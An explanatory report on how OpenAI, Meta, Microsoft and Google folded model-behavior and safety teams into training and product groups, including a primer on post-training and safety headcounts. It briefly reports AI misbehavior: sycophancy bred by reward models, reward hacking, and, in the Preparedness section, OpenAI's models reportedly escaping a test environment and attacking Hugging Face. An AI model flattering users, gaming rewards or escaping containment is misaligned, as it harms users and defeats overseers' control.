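# Moving model-behavior and policy research teams into post-training and product groups at AI developers

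## What behavior teams do, and OpenAI's 2025 merger of its Model Behavior team into Post Training

AI developers such as OpenAI employ people who decide how a language model should treat its users, including how warm or blunt it sounds, whether it admits doubt, which requests it refuses, and how it responds to someone in distress. Other staff study how the models affect jobs, politics or mental health once millions of people use them. Since 2022, several developers have placed teams of both kinds under the larger groups that train models and ship products.

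These moves make it hard to count how many people at a company work on safety. A researcher who trains a model to flatter users less may keep doing the same work under a new manager, and observers disagree about whether she should still be counted. In the best-known case, OpenAI put its Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers under the head of Post Training, the group that prepares its models for release, in August 2025.

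### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The resulting model has learned a lot of information but has no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with five more questions, because text on the internet does both. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and how well it does tasks.

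Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or a stronger model write good replies to a range of requests and engineers train the model to reproduce them. This teaches form quickly, but it can reward the model for confidently making things up, a weakness that Yann Dubois, co-leader of OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, discusses in a 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. If an example answer contains a fact that the model did not learn in pre-training, training on that answer pushes the model toward stating things it has not learned.

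Ratings come next. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person, or another model working from instructions, marks the better one. No company can collect enough of these choices to cover every conversation, so engineers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which puts a number on any answer. In the standard method the gap between two numbers stands for the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

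chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 82 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices.

Some tasks need no raters, such as sums, which have a right answer, and programs, which either pass their tests or fail. Dubois calls these cases "verifiable rewards." He said OpenAI's first reasoning models relied heavily on them, and that the company has since applied the same methods to messier work, where the aim is to be useful to the person who asked. Tone, honesty and flattery belong to this messier work, which has no answer key.

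With a score in hand, engineers turn to reinforcement learning. The model answers a great many requests, each answer gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximize is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how short the leash is. The penalty exists because the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and hard optimization against a stand-in brings out its gaps. If raters have a soft spot for compliments, the reward model will score compliments highly, and before long the chatbot tells people that their ideas are brilliant. This tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them against the facts or their interests, goes by the name of sycophancy, and in April 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to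 GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

Staff then run the candidate model on fixed sets of problems and compare it with its predecessor, and managers decide whether to release it. Post-training staff write some of these tests. An OpenAI job advertisement, preserved by Teal as *Researcher, Agentic Post-Training*, includes among the duties building both the grading systems for training and the checks on "whether a model is ready to ship". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

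In his interview, Dubois said that many teams at OpenAI work on improvements, some for a single field such as coding and others for habits that apply across all fields, such as following instructions. For a given model, he said, perhaps only half of the teams get their improvements into the run, and the rest get theirs into the next one. His own team decides which improvements to include and then carries out the big final run. He was describing the organization that produced GPT-5.5 in 2026, and it may have worked differently a year earlier. But if it worked at all like this in 2025, a behavior team outside Post Training depended on people inside it to get anything into a model.

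### From a written rule to a trained habit

A large part of behavior staff's work is turning rules, such as "do not praise a bad plan", into material that the steps above can use, because writing a rule down does not by itself change the model.

The bad-plan rule first needs a rank among other rules. OpenAI publishes its own rules in the Model Spec. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the latest version with the previous one and finds a new structure built on five values, which ask the model to follow what people actually intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to act for themselves, and take care. The Model Spec also ranks its rules by level. Nobody can override root-level rules, users can explicitly override user-level ones, and guidelines are weak defaults that give way to context. If the bad-plan rule is set at user level, someone who asks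 only for encouragement can get it. At root level, the model would have to point out the flaws anyway, which most people would find very annoying.

Staff next collect or generate hundreds of requests covered by the bad-plan rule and write good answers for some of them. In an invented example, a man writes that he will put his retirement savings into a café in a town where he has never lived, and asks what the model thinks. A good answer would name the worst risk, which is putting all his money into one venture in a market he does not know, and suggest a cheaper trial. Easy cases teach little, and Zvi's main complaint about the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they do not help the model or the reader with difficult cases. Difficult cases for this rule would include a plan that is half good, or a user who has already signed the lease and can no longer back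 out.

The grader scores how well each answer follows the rule. It is often another language model with a scoring guide. For this rule, the guide might give one point for naming the most serious flaw and one for a workable alternative, and take away two for praising the plan as a whole. "What a brave idea!" would then score minus two, and the answer about the cheaper trial would score plus two. A model that attacks every plan would do well on a set of bad plans, so the set also needs good plans, with points for saying that they are good.

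OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it was less sycophantic than earlier models, but users objected that it was cold. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), OpenAI restored users' access to GPT-4o and then updated GPT-5 to make it "warmer and friendlier" without, it said, making it more sycophantic. To support such a claim, a developer has to measure warmth and sycophancy separately and track both during training.

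Finally, staff test the old and new models on plans that were not in the training data, with different wording and perhaps a second message in which the user protests ("I thought you would be supportive"). They count how often each model gives unearned praise. Managers have to decide how much is too much, since no test can settle that.

OpenAI researchers have some evidence that training of this kind works beyond the cases in the training set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. They used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in fields such as health care, law and engineering, and rewarded traits including truthfulness, humility about what the model knows, fairness and concern for the user's well-being. They added only a small amount of this material to the ordinary post-training mix. The model did better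 on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, honesty, sycophancy, mental health conversations and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task). Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training on non-health conversations alone improved results in health. Prompts written to push the model off course affected it far less than they affected the baseline model.

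These are a developer's results about its own method, and nine benchmarks did not improve. Nor has anyone directly compared the method with that of Anthropic, which trains its Claude models from a written "constitution" that explains why it wants certain behavior. Still, the experiment helps explain why a developer might put behavior researchers in post-training. The behavior work consisted of adding a small amount of data to the regular post-training pipeline, which seems hard to do without working closely with the people who run it.

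### Behavior, refusal policy and research on effects

These people do different jobs, and a move into post-training affects each job differently, though press reports tend to group them all under "safety".

Behavior staff write rules for a model's tone, personality, honesty and handling of sensitive requests, and train the model to follow them. Joanne Jang founded OpenAI's Model Behavior team and led the writing of the Model Spec, according to *GPT-4o「靈魂」背後的架構師、OpenAI女神宣布離職*, a profile on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

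Refusal-policy staff decide which requests a model declines or answers only in part. At OpenAI this was the job of the model policy team. Its best-known member, Andrea Vallone, led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental-health distress and has since moved to Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Much of what such a team decides also ends up as training data and graders, but some of its decisions can't be settled by training, such as whether to open a whole category of request to the public.

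Policy researchers study how AI affects society and how developers and governments should handle those effects. They produce papers, forecasts and advice. Tom Cunningham, an economist who did this work at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he complained of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity for OpenAI". His complaint shows how a change of manager could hurt policy research more than behavior work, since a product group can still use a grader for flattery but may not support a paper that finds its product harmful.

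The three kinds of team overlap. Jang headed the behavior team but also wrote about refusal policy. PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang*, an unsigned profile, lists her 2025 essay on why OpenAI was giving up blanket refusals and trying to prevent specific real-world harms. 鉅亨網 writes that later in her time at the company she also worked on guardrails, including efforts to keep users from becoming too attached to the model. Some teams fit none of the three descriptions well. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company spread them across other teams. The team came closest to policy research, but a strict count might leave it out.

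### What safety headcount measures

Safety headcount is the number or share of a company's staff counted as working on safety. The industry has no agreed list of jobs that qualify, so two careful people can get different figures for the same company.

Journalists cite safety team headcounts when well-known safety staff resign. Critics use them to argue that safety has lost ground to products, companies can use them to show commitment, and researchers want them to compare developers. All of these people would probably learn more from how much computing power the safety teams get or how often their objections delay a release, but companies seldom publish those figures. Outsiders can count employees more easily, using staff lists, profiles on professional networks and leaked memos.

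The share of staff who work on safety can also mislead, because it can fall steeply when a company hires salespeople, even if no safety researcher leaves. Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, an organization chart for the news site The Information, put the company at roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026. If 100 of them worked on safety, a number chosen purely for illustration, they would make up 2.2 percent of the staff. The same 100 people would have been 10 percent of a company of 1,000.

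The 14 researchers on the Model Behavior team were roughly 0.3 percent of OpenAI's headcount of 4,500, though the two numbers are from eleven months apart. Leaving them out would barely change safety staff's share of the company. But they would be 14 percent of a safety staff of 100, so how one small team is classified can make a steady safety headcount look like a falling one.

### The August 2025 merger

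Public knowledge of the merger comes from a single news report. In September 2025, TechCrunch described a memo that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had sent to staff in August, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes. Other outlets, including TechBriefly, based their stories on TechCrunch's report. The basic facts are solid because OpenAI confirmed them, but the details depend on TechCrunch's reading of the memo.

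Chen was in a strong position to make this change because OpenAI had given him and two other leaders additional responsibilities in March (*Leadership updates*, 2025). In his memo, he moved the Model Behavior team of roughly 14 researchers into Post Training, a larger research group, where it began reporting to the group's leader, Max Schwarzer.

Chen said the reason was to bring the team's work closer to core model development. TechBriefly adds that the memo reflected a view of a model's personality as a critical factor in its development, but this is the outlet's paraphrase, and not every account attributes the idea to Chen. The stated reason fits the way post-training works. If behavior comes from data and graders that go into the final training run, the people who make them benefit from working closely with the people who assemble the run. The reason could also fit a less welcome motive,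 the wish to have personality serve the product, and outsiders can't tell from public information which motive was behind the move.

The 14-person team contributed to every OpenAI model from GPT-4 onward, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, according to TechBriefly. It worked on reducing sycophancy and on political bias in answers, and it helped define what the models should say about whether AI is conscious. This could be classed as safety work because of the sycophancy research, or as product design because the team also shaped the models' personality.

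The memo came at an awkward time for OpenAI, only weeks after the complaints about GPT-5's coldness. In the same month as those complaints, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that he had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and that the model had failed to challenge them. OpenAI therefore faced both users who wanted a warmer model back and a lawsuit alleging that a warm model had done terrible harm. Either dispute would have been a reason to pay more attention to behavior, but no public evidence connects them to the memo.

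Jang did not move with her team. The week before the news came out, she wrote on X that she was leaving Model Behavior to "begin something new at OpenAI", after nearly four years at the company. She became general manager of OAI Labs, a research group for "inventing and prototyping new interfaces for how people collaborate with AI". She told TechCrunch that she wanted to move beyond the chat format, which people had come to associate with companionship, and beyond agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which emphasize autonomy. She preferred to think of AI systems as instruments.

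The team lost its founder, Jang, and began reporting to Schwarzer at about the same time. In her new post, Jang reported directly to Chen. This makes the merger's effects harder to judge, because a later change in the team's output could come from the new reporting line or from the loss of Jang, who had set the team's direction.

Much of the information needed to judge the move is not public. OpenAI has not said where each of the 14 went, whether all of them stayed in behavior work, or whether the team kept its budget and share of computing power. Most importantly, nobody outside the company knows whether, before August 2025, the team could formally object to a release and, if so, whether it kept that right under Schwarzer.

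Later statements by the people involved add little. Early in 2026, after a run of departures, Chen told the Financial Times that combining research with deployment "strengthens the company's science by speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor", according to TechBriefly. The memo made a similar argument, but Chen was now defending OpenAI's research program as a whole, and he did not mention the Model Behavior team in the remarks TechBriefly carried. Schwarzer, by then a vice president of research, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted "to get back into the weeds in RL [reinforcement learning] research", according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). Jang announced her departure on 7 April 2026, writing that if people remembered one thing about her, she hoped it would be that she had brought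 frog memes and pink type to OpenAI.

By that date, eight months after the memo, both the team's founder and the manager who took it over had left. *OpenAI's big launch*, a July 2026 Platformer article on the year's departures at the company, names both and still describes Jang as "model behavior lead", a post she had given up the previous summer.

An earlier co-lead of post-training, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, also left for Anthropic, in August 2024, NBC DFW reported. Earlier that year, after two safety leaders resigned, OpenAI had named him to a safety and security committee, so at least one post-training leader has held a formal safety role while working to improve ChatGPT. It is unclear from public sources who has run Post Training as a whole since Schwarzer left. Dubois co-leads only one team within it.

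The behavior work has continued inside the group. In *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* (2026), a job advertisement from June, OpenAI assigns Post-Training to make the company's models "safe, efficient, and reliable" before they reach the public. OpenAI lists an opening on its Personality and Model Behavior team, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, under the same department.

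## Similar moves at OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google since 2022

OpenAI had broken up two safety or policy teams before it moved its Model Behavior team in August 2025, and it has rearranged at least three more since then. Meta, Microsoft and Google made similar changes between 2022 and 2024. Headlines tend to say that a company "disbanded" a safety team, whether the whole team carried on under a new manager or its members were scattered across the company. At Microsoft, the people who stayed in the central team lost their jobs five months after their colleagues moved to product groups.

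Companies usually say where they are moving people and why, but they seldom publish how many moved and almost never report a year later what happened to the projects. Several of the cases below therefore lack a headcount or a known outcome.

### Two teams that OpenAI broke up in 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to look for ways to control AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. The co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike's own public explanation, quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

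Superalignment was a technical research team that did no behavior work or policy research. It is relevant here because some later accounts trace Mission Alignment, a very different team, back to it.

OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, did policy research on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were to build, release and govern increasingly capable AI, and advised the company on it. Brundage resigned in October 2024. He wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that the world was not ready either.

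OpenAI split the team up as Brundage left. According to Fortune (2024), he said the economic part of the work would go to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but did not specify what would happen to the other staff. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that other teams would absorb the members and that some of the projects would go to Mission Alignment, which was then about a month old.

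The economic research had a named owner, but Tom Cunningham, the economist who complained that he was being asked to promote OpenAI, left eleven months after the transfer. The rest of the policy work is harder to trace. One researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and governing AI agents, resigned soon after the break-up. The researcher, who had done this work for years and had looked for somewhere to continue it, told colleagues in a farewell Slack message that there no longer seemed to be a place for it inside the company.

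### What Mission Alignment did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. By February 2026, OpenAI had closed the team after about sixteen months and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. It transferred the team's seven employees and described the move as routine reorganization.

Press accounts disagree about what these seven people had been doing. Platformer says their job was to promote the company's mission. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, says the team had six to seven people and helped explain the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public. It says the job may sound superficial, but the team also had a part in safe and trustworthy development, for instance by ensuring that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor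 to Superalignment, while Gizmodo writes that it "seems to have been the successor".

Mission Alignment does not appear to have been the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment four months before Mission Alignment existed and moved its work to the research division. The projects Mission Alignment inherited came from AGI Readiness, a policy team. The shared word "alignment" probably explains part of the confusion. It refers to getting an AI system to do what people intend in "Superalignment" and to keeping a company true to its purpose in "Mission Alignment".

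Data Phoenix's account is the most believable of the four because it allows for both jobs. But the one safety task it describes, checking the company's own operations, involves no experiments on models. On this evidence, Mission Alignment belongs with policy research, with some internal oversight added. The reporting doesn't support counting its seven members as safety researchers.

OpenAI has also not published enough for outsiders to trace some projects after the break-up. For example, a policy project that began in AGI Readiness could have moved to Mission Alignment in late 2024 and then, in early 2026, to whichever team took in the person working on it. Some of Achiam's work continued for a while. Data Phoenix quotes him as saying that as chief futurist he would study how the world will change, which can reasonably be called policy research, though it was now one person's job. He resigned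 in July 2026, five months after taking the title.

### Model policy after Andrea Vallone

Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's model policy team, announced in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. The team stayed together and continued to write refusal policy. Because of the vacancy, OpenAI had it report directly to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, while the company looked for a replacement. OpenAI did not disclose the team's size.

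Vallone's exit is the mildest of the OpenAI cases, and it shows a weakness in counts that rely on news of departures. Gizmodo's timeline of safety leaders who have left OpenAI lists it alongside the end of Superalignment and Mission Alignment, even though her exit did not remove a whole team, as the end of Mission Alignment did.

Her staff did not keep their new manager for long, however. Heidecke himself left eight months later, and the chain above them changed again.

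### Safety systems under a research vice president, July 2026

Safety systems is a whole organization at OpenAI, so the July 2026 change probably affected more safety staff than any of the other changes. Its head, Heidecke, joined OpenAI in 2021 and took over the organization from Lilian Weng in 2024. TNW lists his areas as model alignment, evaluating dangerous capabilities, and rule-based reward systems, which work much like the grader in the bad-plan example.

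In a memo to staff, Chen announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title would be VP of Research and Safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, drawing on a WIRED report, adds that Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, would run safety systems temporarily. Chen argued that safety work belongs close to model development, as he had when he moved Model Behavior. He also told WIRED, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that coordinating safety work had become harder because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk.

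Unlike Max Schwarzer, who took over Model Behavior in 2025, Glaese came from a safety role. According to Gizmodo, she was already OpenAI's head of alignment when she took over the safety teams. TNW still described the change as the second time "in less than two years" that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. If the first time was the end of Superalignment, the interval was twenty-six months.

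Public information shows only part of what became of the work. OpenAI still has an organization called safety systems, and by August a company spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety" with no mention of an interim role. But experienced people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* names Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams who left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. It also cites a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

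The motives are contested. Sales and operations executives left in the same weeks, and a source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Gizmodo concedes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to ship products faster. That seems right, because the public record shows a lot of turnover in a short time, which several explanations could fit.

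### The Preparedness dispute, August 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test models before public release for "catastrophic risks", such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or acting outside human control. The team's first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI gave him a different role in its research organization in 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

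In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and the company called the change part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its planned stock market listing. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts the decision only days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

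OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

News sites that had repeated the story then handled the denial differently. Engadget gave *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) a new headline and apologized for inaccurate information. It added that, as it understood, the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. TNW kept the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and added a note about the denial above it. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division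 of the work among senior staff.

Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness and that separate people lead the work on separate risks and report to the head of safety. They disagree about whether staff organized this way still form a team. If the staff share a plan, meet regularly and produce joint assessments under Jain, OpenAI's description is fair. If each leader runs a separate group and nobody below Jain combines the results, the Financial Times chose a reasonable word. Staff lists from before and after July would help a lot to settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

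Reports also conflict on whether staff lost their jobs. Engadget's original text mentions "staff cuts", whereas TNW writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW's version fits better with Scandinaro's case, since he stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. The review process also continued. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that a Safety Advisory Group may review its risk decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

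### Changes at OpenAI since September 2026

OpenAI's safety staff has kept changing since the summer, mostly through departures. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes Robinson as the leader of the Safety Systems team since 2024, but Heidecke headed the Safety Systems organization in that period, so Robinson more likely led a group within it. He worked on system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's risks and test results. He joined in 2023 as head of policy planning and later moved to safety, a route that the usual accounts of absorbed teams leave out. A month before he left, he wrote that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough."

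OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this, saying they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. The firings reduced the number of safety researchers by three but did not involve a reorganization.

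For comparison, OpenAI broke up its robotics team, which had nothing to do with safety, in November 2026. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that robotics research went to Chen, and applied robotics and hardware went to the group under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said the change would speed up progress because its general models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organization. Altman had been telling staff to drop "side quests", and the company had already cut back Sora, its video generator.

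The robotics case makes it harder to infer from the earlier moves that OpenAI is hostile to safety, because the company generally seems to fold specialist teams into its main research and product groups. The loss is different for a safety team, though, because people relied on it to object to releases, which nobody expected of the robotics team.

### Meta's Responsible AI team, 2022 and 2023

Meta moved its Responsible AI team twice in about eighteen months. The team worked to prevent harm from the company's AI, including unfair treatment of some groups of users. In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organization to bring AI work closer to its products, and it placed Responsible AI in its Social Impact group. That September, it closed a separate team, Responsible Innovation, whose roughly two dozen engineers and ethicists had examined the possible harms of new products. Meta said most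 of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company.

Meta made the second move in November 2023, when it split up its Responsible AI team. Most of the staff went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the rest went to the AI infrastructure division. Verdict, relaying a report by The Information, describes the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI but does not say how many staff moved. A spokesperson said that the change would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs" and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

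Meta has published little that would show whether the staff it moved into product groups kept working on safety. They may well have spent most of their time making their group's models safer, or they may have gradually shifted to whatever the group needed most. With no central team left, nobody at Meta had the task of tracking what they worked on.

In June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a startup that tested AI systems for weaknesses and sold safeguards for them. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and their co-founder Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who runs the FAIR research lab. So Meta put these specialists inside its model-building organization from the start.

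Meta and the group parted ways four months later. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson said, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), published on 2 October. People Matters says in its headline that Meta fired the group, and it attributes the split to differences in working styles. Meta says it remains committed to work on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The episode is weak evidence against the idea that a company can easily rebuild a safety team by hiring an existing one, because it is a single case and neither side has explained in detail what went wrong.

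### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft provides the clearest record of what can happen after a team moves into product groups. Its ethics and society team helped product designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles and looked for risks in new products, including those built on OpenAI's models. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

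In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team into individual product teams and left about seven people on the central team. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the staff that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was evolving and more of its energy would go into the groups building the products. Microsoft eliminated the remaining positions in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people.

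Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on the subject, and said it was increasing its investment in the area. But it lost the people whose job was to turn those rules into changes to particular products, except for any who still did that work inside the product teams. No public figures show how many of the roughly two dozen people who moved were still doing it a year later.

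The order of events also matters for any comparison with OpenAI. The October 2022 transfer looked much like OpenAI's in 2025, with a similar reason and number of people. The layoffs came afterwards, when the central group was already small. A count of safety staff in November 2022, right after the transfer, might reasonably have included all 30.

### Google's Responsible AI staff

In April 2024, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models, to be closer to model development. He sent other responsibility teams to Google's central Trust and Safety group, which handles abuse and harmful content. He did not say how many people were moving.

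Pichai gave much the same reason that Chen would give in August 2025. Google DeepMind already employed people to work on safety and responsibility, so the new arrivals could join colleagues in their own field. The Meta staff who moved to the generative AI group in 2023 joined an organization that was less than a year old and had been set up to build products. This difference may be why the Google move drew less criticism. Google has not reported separately on what the transferred staff did, so it is unclear whether their work went better.

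### Anthropic's different arrangement

In March 2026, Anthropic instead put three groups that research the effects of AI into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the Institute began with around 30 people. According to Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks*, the Frontier Red Team tests models for security risks, such as whether they can find and exploit software flaws; the Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude; and the economics group measures which work customers automate with it.

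The Institute is also a reorganization that put three teams under one new leader, Clark, but his job is to study public benefit and share findings outside the company. The Decoder reports that his new title is Head of Public Benefit. Techzine calls him head of public affairs, which would suggest a role closer to lobbying. The Decoder's title seems more likely to be right, because Techzine also reports that a separate policy organization under Sarah Heck handles matters such as export rules and model safety. Clark told The Verge that he had no concerns about funding for the research.

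Anthropic says in *Societal Impacts* that the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behavior, new evaluations and product improvements. The Institute also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI, partly to connect economic research more closely with model training. Anthropic has thus tried to create the short path from research to the model that Chen and Pichai wanted, while keeping the researchers outside the model-building groups. It is hard to judge from Anthropic's own description whether this works.

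It is also unclear how far this counterexample extends to behavior work. Anthropic's *Research* lists Alignment, Economics, Engineering, Frontier Red Team, Interpretability, Societal Impacts and Science groups, but has no separate entry for the people who shape Claude's character. They may belong to one of these groups or to an unlisted training group. If they work in training, Anthropic has the same arrangement for them that OpenAI chose in 2025. The contrast between the two companies is therefore clear only for policy research.

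The table sets out the main cases, including the 2025 merger for comparison. "Not public" means that no reliable staff number is available.

| Case | What the team did | Staff | Where they went | Reason given | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible AI, June 2022 | Prevented harm from Meta's AI | Not public | Social Impact group | Bring AI work closer to products | Continued as a team until November 2023 |
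| Microsoft, ethics and society, October 2022 | Applied responsible-AI principles to products | About 30 at its peak | Most to product teams, about 7 stayed | Speed and more work inside product groups | Microsoft cut the last 7 or so jobs in March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | As above | Not public | Most to generative AI, the rest to AI infrastructure | Scale for future needs | Meta promised continued support; no later account |
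| Google, Responsible AI, April 2024 | Studied and reduced harms from AI models | Not public | Google DeepMind | Closer to where models are built | Joined existing safety staff; no separate account |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Researched control of highly capable AI | Not public | Broader research | Both leaders had left | Absorbed into other research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Policy research | Not public | Chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams | Its leader had resigned | Economic part had a named owner; some projects lost their new home in 2026 |
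| OpenAI, Model Behavior, August 2025 | Personality, sycophancy, political bias | About 14 | Post Training | Closer to core model development | Continues in Post-Training |
| OpenAI, model policy, November 2025 | Refusal policy | Not public | Stayed together under Heidecke | Its leader was leaving | Continued; new managers again in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | Explained and promoted the mission, some oversight | 7 | Various teams | Routine reorganization | Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July 2026 |
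| Anthropic Institute, March 2026 | Research on security, society and the economy | About 30 | New unit under Jack Clark | Bring research on AI's effects together | Continues, with findings passed to model teams |
| OpenAI, safety systems, July 2026 | Safeguards and risk tests | Not public | Mia Glaese, VP of Research and Safety | Integration and faster release cycles | Continues under Saachi Jain |
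| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Tests for catastrophic risks | Not public | Separate leaders for each risk, reporting to Jain | Streamlining, by the Financial Times' account | OpenAI says the team still exists |

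## The view that moved staff are still safety staff because the work is the same

When Mark Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, he told WIRED's Maxwell Zeff that it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions." On this view, a researcher who trains a model to flatter users less does safety work whoever manages her. She still counts as safety staff after moving into the group that trains the model, because the move only gives her more influence over it.

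Chen was defending a reorganization and did not propose a way to count safety staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, came closer to doing so during the legal fight between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running news post, he said about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. His count included the alignment team, which helps train the models, and the model policy team. He also said other teams now do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

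Kolter therefore counted people at least partly by the work they do. But the groups the post says he listed do not include the Personality and Model Behavior team in Post-Training. Even when a member of the company's board counts staff by their work, the count may leave out those in the best-known merger.

### What an earlier role means

Chen argued in his memo to staff that faster training and shorter release intervals had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." According to TNW, his reasoning was that safety staff should take part in decisions about a model from the start, instead of reviewing it at a final checkpoint before launch.

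A review at the end of training leaves few choices because the company has already paid for the training run and usually has a launch date in mind. A reviewer who finds a fault can ask for a delay, accept the fault or suggest a filter that hides it. Someone who was there when engineers chose the training data might have prevented the fault at much lower cost.

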